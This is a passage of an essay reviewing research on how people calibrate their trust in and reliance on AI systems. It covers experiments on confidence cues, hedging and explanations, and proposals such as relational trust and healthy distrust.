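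Suppose two writers, Ana and Ben, judge true-or-false statements about railways, and both disagree with the model on the same 100. Sixty are about dates, and the model is right on 54 of these. The other 40 are about passenger numbers, and it is right on only 12. Nothing else distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Following the model every time would give each writer 66 right answers. The best policy is to follow it on dates and ignore it on passenger numbers, which gives 54 + 28 = 82.

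Ana follows the model on 50 of the dates and 10 of the passenger numbers. Ben follows it on all 60 dates and 20 of the passenger numbers. On average, they would do as follows:

| | Times following the model | Right answers | Best possible at that reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 60 | 82 | 82 |
| Ana | 60 | 70 | 82 |
| Ben | 80 | 74 | 74 |

Ana follows the model exactly as often as she should, but in some of the wrong cases, so she gets 12 fewer answers right than she would with the best policy. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. Ben gets eight fewer right because he follows the model too often, though he could not have chosen the cases better given how often he follows it. This is reliance loss. The best policy gets 16 more answers right than always following the model, and Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of those 16, so Ana's loss is 75% and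 Ben's is 50%.

Advice to trust the model less might help Ben if he applied it to passenger numbers, but it would not help Ana, who needs to learn where the model is weak. The example also shows how far outcome scores can mislead. Even the best policy scores only 82% on each of Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, because it follows the model in 54 of the 66 cases where the model is right and ignores it in 28 of the 34 where the model is wrong.

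Measuring losses in right answers, or whatever else is at stake, also shows whether a departure from the ideal reliance level matters. If Ana and the model were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, she would do equally well on average however much she relied on it. A researcher who measured only her distance from an ideal level could then report a serious problem even though she lost no right answers on average.

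Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations from the AI had not improved people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, correcting people's overall level of trust would hardly have helped them.

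The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well anyone could have done, which is hard to estimate when almost every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues compared participants with an ideal person who in effect knew how each case had turned out. This reintroduces hindsight by counting errors nobody could have foreseen as failures of discrimination. They report that their conclusions held when they instead grouped similar cases and gave the ideal person only the odds for each group.

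Both this method and the scores from Schemmer and colleagues require people to have their own answer before they see the AI's. The railway writer usually asks because she doesn't have one. Neither method lets people look something up, but her real choice is closer to one between accepting the AI's answer and checking it.

### Whether only behaviour matters

A critic could argue that if behaviour can be right when trust is wrong, trust doesn't matter. A screener's bad decision harms a family, whatever she felt about the tool. On this view, researchers should measure what people do and stop asking about their attitudes.

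Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues give this view some support in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022). They note that nobody can say what separates a 5 from a 6 on a seven-point trust scale, or what a designer should do about the difference, and that in several studies people's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. They also propose that researchers stop trying to define and measure trust in advance, and study things that designers can use, such as whether an explanation is helpful. The experiments on moral advice also give this view some support, since participants' ratings of an adviser revealed little about its influence on them.

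The main reply is that attitudes govern what people do in new situations. When an error would cost 1,000, the users who believe the model is right 70%, 95% and 99% of the time all check its answers, so an observer can't tell them apart. If an error would cost only 100, one of them stops checking when it is still worthwhile. The colleague who thinks the model is never wrong behaves well while his employer requires a second source. If he moves to a job without that requirement, he will probably copy in everything the model produces without checking it.

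Older research on automation supports this reply. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe studies in which people used the automated systems they trusted and avoided the others, and operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. The evidence on moral advice is more mixed. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied how 2,604 people saw such advisers. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future, according to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*. But Landes and colleagues' results suggest that many of these people would still follow the next piece of advice. So the reply is stronger for a specific belief, such as how often a model gets dates right, than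 for a general rating of trustworthiness.

The critic can answer that behaviour includes what a person would do if the stakes were different. If a check costs 2 and someone starts checking only once an error would cost about 6.7, she acts as if the model were right 70% of the time, and a researcher can work that out without asking her how much she trusts it. This makes the disagreement much smaller, because a record of what she would do in every situation would contain most of what anyone wants to know about her attitude.

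But the calculation works only if the researcher knows how bad an error seems to her. A second person might start checking at the same point even though she correctly believes the model is right 95% of the time, because errors seem six times as bad to her as to the first person. Showing them the model's record should change only the first person's behaviour, because the second already knows how accurate the model is.

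## What studies of users show

A model's track record is useful only to people who can adjust their trust or behaviour to match it. To test whether people can do this, researchers usually give them a task with known answers and a system that gets some of those answers wrong.

### Users' confidence and the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 adults in the United States to each judge 40 answers from a language model, using only its explanations. Some saw answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and others saw short trivia answers by GPT-4o mini. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, which measures their belief about the model, not their reliance on it. Those with multiple-choice questions then also chose their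 own answer.

The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its internal probabilities, which participants never saw. To compare both kinds of confidence with the truth, they sorted the judgments into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and measured the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Their confidence in the answers matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Among people who judged GPT-3.5, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

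Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the models' range of confidence fairly evenly, which probably included more hard ones than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right, PaLM2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%. Someone who knew how well GPT-3.5 usually did on such tests could still have overestimated its accuracy on these questions.

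The results on discrimination are less open to this objection, because AUROC does not depend directly on how many answers are right:

| | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Participants scored only slightly above chance (0.5), while the models' scores were within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in other research. So the models had information about their likely errors that their explanations left out, and this omission caused at least part of the users' difficulty.

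Participants chose the model's answer to 82% of the multiple-choice questions. The model was right on about half of all the questions but only 39% of those where participants overrode it, so they tended to reject answers that were more likely to be wrong. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time, so overriding the model slightly lowered their accuracy.

### Length and hedging

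In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had 179 people judge answers with explanations of different lengths. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in answers when the opening phrase expressed more certainty.

People's confidence in an answer also rose with the length of its explanation, and was lowest when there was no explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. But the extra words did not help people find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

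Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording regardless of how confident the model was. "I am sure" could introduce an answer the model had little confidence in. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they then analyzed only the judgments where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

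This is encouraging, but it is a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a model whose hedges were consistently meaningful. People who did might learn to take the hedges more seriously or stop noticing them. Even in the chosen subset, better judgment did not lead to better final answers. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful, but they knew too little about the subject to replace it with a better one. Such a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

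*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with a first-person hedge, people reported less confidence in it and agreed with it less often.

### Errors in visible reasoning

Many models can show the steps that lead to an answer, which might give users something better than tone to judge by. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 online workers. Each worker judged one case, made up of a picture and a description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning written by GPT-4V. The researchers left some chains intact and put one error into each of the others.

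Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. The first question measures how well people scrutinised the reasoning. The trust rating measures their attitude, but participants never had to act on the verdict.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
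|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Treated as a confidence signal, these yes-or-no reports have an AUROC of about 0.77 for contradictions, 0.75 for invented details and 0.62 for missing steps. The first two are well above the 0.59 or 0.60 that people achieved when judging whole answers from explanations. People seem to be better at finding errors when the evidence is in front of them, although they were also asked directly about errors, which gave them a reason to look that most users don't have. Missing steps leave nothing on the page to notice, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced unaided.

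Agreement with the verdict was strongly correlated with trust (0.82), and Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a system when they like its verdict. Average trust also fell by a full point when the reasoning contained an invented detail, and people who reported an error tended to trust the system less (a correlation of −0.45), so the paper goes too far in claiming that trust is "decoupled" from finding errors. The correlations don't show whether people who agreed with the verdict read less carefully or people who found an error agreed less.

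The researchers also varied the tone. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40%, but agreement and trust hardly changed. A questionnaire about trust would not have detected this effect. The estimate combines intact and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors, real or imagined, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from intact reasoning.

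### Learning about a system's limits

Another approach is to tell people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, did this with 418 people in the United Kingdom and an image classifier that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 15 of its predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the system, and a map of the areas that influenced the result.

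Participants received one of five introductions. Some saw no example predictions, and others saw confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a skin photograph could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated each prediction from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy. Participants in the top tenth at estimating accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus. All the measures were self-reported, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would follow the system's advice.

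The three ratings were almost interchangeable, averaging 70, 70 and 72, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. These participants did not distinguish in their ratings between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate.

The demonstration of limits had a modest effect. People who saw it differed from people who saw no examples in how closely their trust in single predictions matched the system's measured performance, but only on three of the six performance measures. The demonstration had no lasting effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

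The particular set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions they saw were. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody noticed. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, the ratings would be exactly right for people whose set was 70% accurate and 20 points too high for people whose set was 50% accurate, so the set would explain all the variation in the gap. A better test is whether the trust ratings themselves differed between sets, and the set explained only about 6% of the variation in those ratings.

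Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because participants never learned which predictions were right, and the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case failed to give usable estimates. The railway writer who looks up 20 answers can learn more than these participants could, because looking them up shows which ones were right.

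### Highlights, warnings and withheld answers

Designers can mark the doubtful parts of an answer with colour or highlighting. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual, and said it made answers easier to check. But people may like a cue and still not use it well. Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues titled their 2026 paper on visual uncertainty cues *More is not better*, and an experiment on the level of detail in such cues shows how they can fail.

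*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty to people who made decisions with a language model's help. One version marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), another marked it on the relations the answer claimed between things, and a third gave one rating for the whole answer. Marking tokens led people to agree with the model more often but made them no better at detecting its errors. Although the cues were meant to prompt checking, marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty.

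Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of changing people's reliance on GPT-4o. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas (403) and jellybeans (856) in photographs of two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from the model, and answered again. The advice could be good or bad, and accurate answers earned a bonus. One group saw the plain advice. The other three groups saw it with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the direct answer removed so that they had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

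All three changes could reduce overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance in general, so people also followed less of the good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Removing the direct answer helped people keep their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took much longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less.

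Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. In some conditions, confidence rose more when people chose wrongly between the advice and their own answer than when they chose correctly, so confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on the model wisely.

### Following a confidence label

A study of simple confidence labels found the strongest effect on behaviour. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After each first answer, people saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could then change their answer. The researchers had written the advice themselves, without using AI, and made it right on ten of the puzzles.

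On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, right advice had low confidence or wrong advice had high confidence, and on five the confidence was medium. People's accuracy rose from that of their first answers by 20 percentage points where the label matched the advice and by two points where it did not. Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions.

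"Calibrated" is used unusually here to describe a single answer whose label turned out to fit, which is closer to discrimination than to the calibration of a set of probabilities. Every participant saw a mix of labels that fitted and labels that didn't. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label fitted on eight, barely better than chance. A person who followed all the confident advice and ignored all the unconfident advice would gain on those eight and lose on the other seven. The results are good evidence that people follow labels, but they don't show that people can tell a useful label from a useless one.

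People who had the right answer usually kept it when wrong advice was labelled as confident. Labelling correct advice as uncertain did more harm, because people who had the wrong answer then kept it far more often than they corrected it.

The researchers also asked how useful people found the advice, on a scale of 1 to 4. Ratings averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. Whether the label fitted made a much smaller difference, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09.

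### How people decide what to check

In everyday use, people choose their own questions and can look things up. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, about 38% said they always checked its output, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did.

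Many of the selective checkers described something like the rule of weighing the expected loss from a wrong answer against the effort of checking. One said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. The harm is the size of the possible loss, while the other two bear on how likely the answer is to be right, or at least on how well the person can judge that without help.

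Another participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so this person was probably using "trust" to mean how readily they would act on an answer, which sensibly depends on the stakes. Ryser and colleagues count such adjustments as calibrated trust, but the adjustments are better evidence of calibrated trusting behaviour than of calibrated trust.

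Others relied on intuition and checked only what looked odd. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one wrote. This takes almost no effort and catches absurd mistakes. But hallucinations are by definition plausible, and results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people going by impression can tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance on subjects they don't know. Ryser and colleagues recommend that users include intuition in their judgment but acknowledge that it can create unjustified confidence.

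These are people's accounts of their own habits, and a few contradicted themselves, saying they verified everything but also admitting they relied uncritically on the model's summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a much larger survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Their own participants, recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, may have been unusually careful.

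Users did not usually reject AI systems after bad experiences. About half of respondents said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, a fifth reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the large drops happened during the survey, which showed an example to people who had not known about hallucinations. These people were responding to evidence, although one example gives little indication of how often such errors occur.

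### What the measures capture

These results are hard to combine because researchers have long measured trust in different ways. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers published since 1992 on attempts to calibrate trust. The measures included long questionnaires, single questions, sliding scales, compliance with advice, response times, eye movements and brain activity.

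The most common test of calibration was whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this is only a relative measure. People who expect 80% accuracy from a system that achieves 60%, and 95% from one that achieves 90%, have ranked the systems correctly but overtrust both. Correlations between trust and reliability have a similar weakness, because someone can react to every change in a system's reliability and still react too much or too little.

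Only 18 of the papers compared people's reliance with an ideal. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could give some of the images to an automated aid. The researchers used the rewards for speed and accuracy to calculate how many images people should have given to the aid. This provides an absolute standard for behaviour but does not isolate trust, since people may give the aid extra images to save work.

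Measuring attitudes and measuring behaviour can also lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study of automated vehicles in which explaining the vehicles' abilities and limits raised people's trust in both a more capable vehicle and a less capable one. The explanation also reduced accidents with the less capable vehicle, although the increase in trust alone might have suggested that it encouraged overtrust.

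The newer experiments also measure trust in different ways. Steyvers and colleagues collected probabilities, which can be compared directly with a model's accuracy. Park and colleagues collected trust ratings from 1 to 7, which can show whether trust fell when the reasoning got worse but can't be compared directly with accuracy, because nobody knows which rating a system deserves. Bo and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers, which shows reliance but not the belief behind it. Combining such measures into one score, as CRiDiT did, hides the cases where they conflict.

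### Rates, single answers and short experiments

The experiments provide little evidence about whether people can learn how often a system is right, as the rate reading requires. To learn this, people need to find out whether some of its answers were correct. Steyvers and colleagues asked for judgments based on explanations alone, Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants the diagnoses, and Bo and colleagues gave each person only four questions, with good and bad advice chosen at random. People in the first study overestimated the models' accuracy. In the second, average estimates were close to the system's accuracy on the cases people saw, but Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be due to chance. Neither result shows what people could learn from a fair sample of checked answers.

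The evidence on single answers is stronger, and it counts against the case-by-case reading. Without a way to check, people told right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance, and most interventions did more to change how much people relied on a system than to improve their choice of when to rely on it. Better cues could help, because the models' own confidence was a better guide than people's impressions. But people who matched that confidence perfectly would still have an AUROC of only 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

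People responded to hedges, confidence labels and errors they found in the reasoning, which is part of what the responsive reading requires. But they also responded to length and to nearly worthless labels, so responsiveness alone is not enough.

Most of these tasks also took away the option of looking up the answer, which is the choice that matters most to the railway writer. Steyvers and colleagues told people who judged trivia answers not to look them up, and Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine could not easily answer. This keeps searches from affecting the results, but the experiments then measure how well people judge answers they cannot check. In ordinary use, someone who judges single answers poorly may still do well by looking up the important ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* did record link clicks and web searches, and it found a harmful effect that counting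 agreements alone would have missed.

Tasks with known answers also leave out much of what people ask AI models, such as whether to take a job. Short tasks cannot show how trust develops over months, or what people do when a mistake costs them more than a small bonus. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96 papers. A later field study, *Missing Pieces* (2024), followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The researchers expected drivers to trust the tool less when it showed a range instead of a single figure, but trust scores did not differ significantly between the designs. Records of real conversations show what users say next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, mostly not what they privately believe or later decide.

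GPT-3.5, PaLM2, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have also all been superseded, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like those in the experiments. The measured size, and even the direction, of people's errors in judging accuracy may therefore be out of date. Someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right overtrusts a model that is right half the time, but undertrusts one that is right 95% of the time. The tendency to treat length and a confident tone as signs of accuracy is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on the reader as well as the model. Rarer errors may also be harder to learn from, because a person who checks 20 answers from a model that is 95% accurate will find one mistake on average, but more than a third of the time will find none.

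## Proposals to replace matching

Users find it hard to match their trust to a system's reliability, and researchers struggle to measure whether users have done so. Some critics also think matching is the wrong aim, because a person could know exactly how often a system is right and still be badly served by it.

### Trusting as a process

In 2021, John Lee and Erin Chiou proposed revising the account of trust that Lee had written with Katrina See in *Trust in Automation*. As Mehrotra and colleagues summarise it, they argued that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. In their view, the aim should be to support a process of trusting, through automation that responds to people, rather than to maximise or calibrate trust.

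In 2004, Lee and See already described trust as changing with experience and as tied to a person's goals. But in their account, the person did most of the adjusting. The operator had to learn what the machine could do and switch it on or off accordingly.

*Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023), a dissertation supervised by John Lee, explains why matching no longer seemed enough. Researchers used to assume that an operator and a machine shared a goal, because the machine was there to assist. A system that works more like a colleague may pursue a goal that conflicts with the person's.

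Suppose software plans the routes for a delivery firm's 20 drivers, and gives one of them a longer round so that the whole fleet finishes an hour earlier. The driver knows the software estimates travel times very well, but he ignores the new route because he thinks it is unfair. Li warns of this reaction, in which someone sees a decision made for the whole team as competition and stops using the system. Correcting the driver's estimate of the software's accuracy would not help, because it is already right. Telling him the reason for the longer round, or letting him swap it for another, might help.

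Li reports that Chiou and John Lee ask designers to consider four aspects of such an interaction. The "situation" includes what each side wants and how much each depends on the other. The "strategy" is what each can do, including whether the driver can refuse a round. "Sequence" concerns timing, including whether he hears about the change before he sets off. "Semiotics" covers what he and the software communicate to each other.

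Li also retells a case from Johnson and Vera (2019) about an AI planner that NASA worked on in 2002. The planner could produce the best schedule for a day's activities at the press of a button, but the mission nearly dropped this feature because people found the schedules hard to change and check. Better calibrated trust would not have made the schedules easier to change.

Responding to people is a vaguer aim than matching a number. Chiou and Jessica Lee (not the Lee of the earlier papers) acknowledge this criticism in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* and have begun to make the idea measurable. They define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide what would be useful in varied situations, given particular goals. For instance, a fast answer is not responsive if it interrupts someone at a bad moment.

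Their draft checklist has five criteria for a responsive machine: it has the resources its task requires, anticipates its user's needs, makes clear who is doing what, detects changes in its surroundings, and puts shared goals first. To see whether earlier research supports these criteria, they collected 2,981 titles and selected 315 for full review. They report substantial support for all five, though more for some details than for others. They have not yet tested the checklist on people.

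A harder problem is that a responsive system can win more trust than it deserves. Suppose the railway writer's model learns that she dislikes caveats and stops including them. It now suits her better and she enjoys working with it more, but she is less likely to notice a doubtful passenger number. Explaining what has gone wrong requires comparing her trust with what the model can do. The checklist in effect calibrates trust in this way, because it requires a machine to tell the person in good time when it cannot do a task as expected.

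Another difficulty with the criterion about shared goals is that the goals may not be the user's. Chiou and Jessica Lee, whose project has support from the US Department of Defense, give the example of a commander's goals, which they want the machine to favour even over the user's. That may be right for an army, but it gives the user a reason to be careful. Mehrotra and colleagues like the relational approach but add that researchers must first study human values, social norms and conflicts and build what they learn into AI systems, which would be most of the work.

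Under this proposal, calibration is one part of good design but is not enough on its own. I find that persuasive, but it is more modest than the claim that calibration is not the goal.

### Decisions without a right answer

A system can respond to a person's goals only if she has some idea of what they are. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) considers decisions in which she may have no idea what her goals are.

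They imagine a hiker at a fork in an unfamiliar trail, with fog over both paths and a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter and should take less time. The path is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter under. The storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

Suppose the tool is right about distances 99 times in 100 and the hiker knows this. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated on the rate reading, and the advice she followed this time was also correct. But she may still have decided badly, because it might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back, or call a more experienced hiker.

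Benk and Sokol explain the difficulty with a distinction from decision theory. In a small-world problem, a person knows her options and what could follow from each. She may not know the probabilities, but she could in principle learn them. In a large-world problem, she cannot list everything that might happen, or cannot get the information she would need. Leonard Savage, a statistician and a founder of modern decision theory, thought it ridiculous to apply expected utility maximisation to large-world problems.

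The railway writer's choice between accepting a date and looking it up is close to a small-world problem. The date is right or wrong, and she can estimate how much effort a check would take and how much harm a mistake would do her. The hiker has no comparable list of options and outcomes. She has not decided how much she cares about speed compared with shelter, and she may not have thought of turning back.

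On this argument, calibration requires a right answer to judge the system against, and for many large-world decisions nobody has one. It also requires goals that stay the same while the system is giving advice. If the tool keeps reporting distances, the hiker may come to see the problem as getting down quickly, and will then judge the tool by a standard it helped create.

Trusting the tool is only one way to handle uncertainty. Benk and Sokol take others from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The hiker could follow a rule, such as always turning back when she hears thunder. She could take small, reversible steps, or pick a path arbitrarily. Relying on the tool is a form of delegating. Calibrated trust helps her judge whether the tool is fit for the job, but not whether she should delegate the decision at all. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to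 help with that question too, and with working out the goals and options.

One could reply that calibration just needs a better formal theory, such as Guo and colleagues' framework, which measures how much people lose by relying on an AI too often or in the wrong cases. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework assumes people know how much they value each outcome, update their beliefs rationally, and can compare their decisions with an optimal one. In their view, it works only because someone has already settled what the decision is about. Hullman and colleagues propose that researchers treat studies without such a framework as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this would exclude the decisions they care about most.

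This seems right about the hiker's decision as a whole. But most large-world decisions contain smaller questions that do have answers. Here they include whether the left path is shorter, as the tool claims, whether it has trees, how long hikers usually take on it, and how likely a storm is in the next hour. People can record how often a tool gets each kind of question right, so the hiker can, for example, trust it more on distances than on storms.

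Benk and Sokol go too far in calling the question of which path is fastest, or which will not lead to a head injury, badly specified or unanswerable. Nobody can promise the hiker that she won't fall, but records of past accidents and walking times could support a rough probability, and that forecast can be well or badly calibrated. Someone deciding whether to take a job can likewise test a model's output on salaries and commuting times, though not its prediction of whether she will be happy there.

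However, answering the smaller questions does not settle the decision. The hiker's mistake, if she made one, was to ask about length when she needed to know about shelter. Reliable answers may even encourage this kind of mistake by drawing attention to whatever the tool can measure. High reliability on each question also does not guarantee high reliability on all of them together. If the hiker needs five facts and the tool is right about each 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time.

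The problem of calibration also arises at the higher levels where Benk and Sokol want AI to help. Suppose a better tool asks the hiker what she cares about and then lists her options, but leaves out a mountain hut 200 metres behind her. She has to decide how far to rely on the list, just as she did with the distance. Experienced hikers could judge whether such tools often omit important options, even though there may be no perfect list to compare with.

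Benk and Sokol accept much of this. They say that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems and that they are criticizing its use as a general-purpose approach. They also admit that judging a decision by how well someone made it can seem absurd when that person ends up with a head injury.

### Relying and staying watchful

If nobody can predict what might go wrong, it makes sense to keep looking for signs that something has. Several researchers think this watchfulness is a separate attitude that a single scale of trust does not measure.

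In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that people who follow advice to trust a system less will rely less on its right answers as well as its wrong ones. To avoid overtrust, people need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a particular answer. Peters and Visser therefore recommend enough trust to use the system, together with a healthy amount of distrust.

They take the idea that someone can have both trust and distrust from a 1998 paper on relationships at work by Roy Lewicki and two colleagues. There, trust comes from expecting another party to do good, and distrust from expecting it to do harm. A person without trust lacks hope and confidence, while a person who distrusts is wary and vigilant. Someone with a lot of both will pursue the opportunities a relationship offers and keep monitoring its risks. The railway writer would have both if she used the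 model for every chapter but watched for odd passenger numbers.

Some experiments suggest that distrust can be useful. In unusual situations, where routine strategies are less helpful, people in a distrustful state of mind did better than people in a trusting one. In other experiments, distrust improved memory, and in one of these, people in a trusting state accepted more misinformation. But the psychologist Ruth Mayo calls distrust a "double-edged sword", because it also leads people to disbelieve things that are true. She recommends pausing before deciding either way. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pausing helps only people who already know something about the subject, and that people often ask an AI because they don't.

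Vigilance therefore cannot do all that Peters and Visser want from it. They want people to be kept from relying on a system if, and only if, relying on it would be wrong, which is the case-by-case standard again. A vigilant writer still sees nothing odd about a wrong date that is plausible. Her vigilance helps when it leads her to look the date up, or when the error leaves a sign she can notice.

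She may also not need a second attitude to be vigilant. If she expects the model to get 30% of passenger numbers wrong, she already has reason enough to check the important ones. A separate expectation of harm becomes useful when some errors do more damage than others. Suppose two models each give 80 good answers in 100. For the other 20, one answers "I don't know" and the other makes something up. She can expect equal benefit from both and much more harm from the second.

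A user cannot sensibly expect a model to help her with 90% of her questions and mislead her on 90% of the same questions. When trust and distrust are both high, they probably concern different things. In an example from Paaßen and colleagues, a person trusts a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrusts it on others. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity already allows for this, since it lets trust vary between a system's functions. Alternatively, "distrust" may mean a habit of monitoring the system rather than a prediction that it will mislead her, and that habit is easily compatible with high trust.

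### The evidence for two dimensions

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues, for instance, found that negative items, such as "the system is suspicious", fit a scale of their own. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) asks whether such results show two separate attitudes or only reflect how the questions are worded.

Wording could produce this result. Suppose people have only one attitude, trust, but some tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. That habit raises their answers to positive and negative items alike. If trust varies three times as much as the habit (measured by variance) and the two are unrelated, the correlation between positive and negative items will be −0.5, even with no other source of error. Without the habit, it would be −1. A researcher could easily conclude from the weaker correlation that trust and distrust are related but separate,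 even though these people have only one attitude towards the system.

This does not prove that the finding is an artefact. To find out, researchers would need to test whether trust and distrust have different causes or lead to different behaviour. Peters and Visser point out that two studies often cited for the distinction, on online banking and on recommender systems, linked both attitudes to the same causes. The banking study also linked them to the same consequence, the intention to use the service, but suggested that monitoring might be a better outcome to study for distrust.

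*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of discussions on Reddit, has a similar weakness. It describes distrust as different in kind from the absence of trust, but most of its categories form pairs of opposites, such as reliability and unreliability, competence and incompetence, and transparency and opaqueness. It defines integrity as following ethical principles that users accept, and dishonesty as failing to follow them. Of the seven categories of distrust, only deception has no obvious opposite among the six categories of trust.

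Visser and colleagues, who favour the distinction, write that empirical tests are still scarce. They add that, according to an earlier review by Vaske, most work on the two-dimensional view repeats common-sense assumptions instead of providing evidence.

The practical advice holds even if distrust is not an attitude separate from trust. Peters and Visser consider a chatbot with a new feature that helps people find its mistakes. Trust in the chatbot might fall as people find more mistakes, or it might stay the same or even rise, because people are more willing to rely on something they can check. A trust score alone could not show whether the feature worked. Researchers can solve this by also recording how closely people monitor the chatbot.

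### Distrusting a certified system

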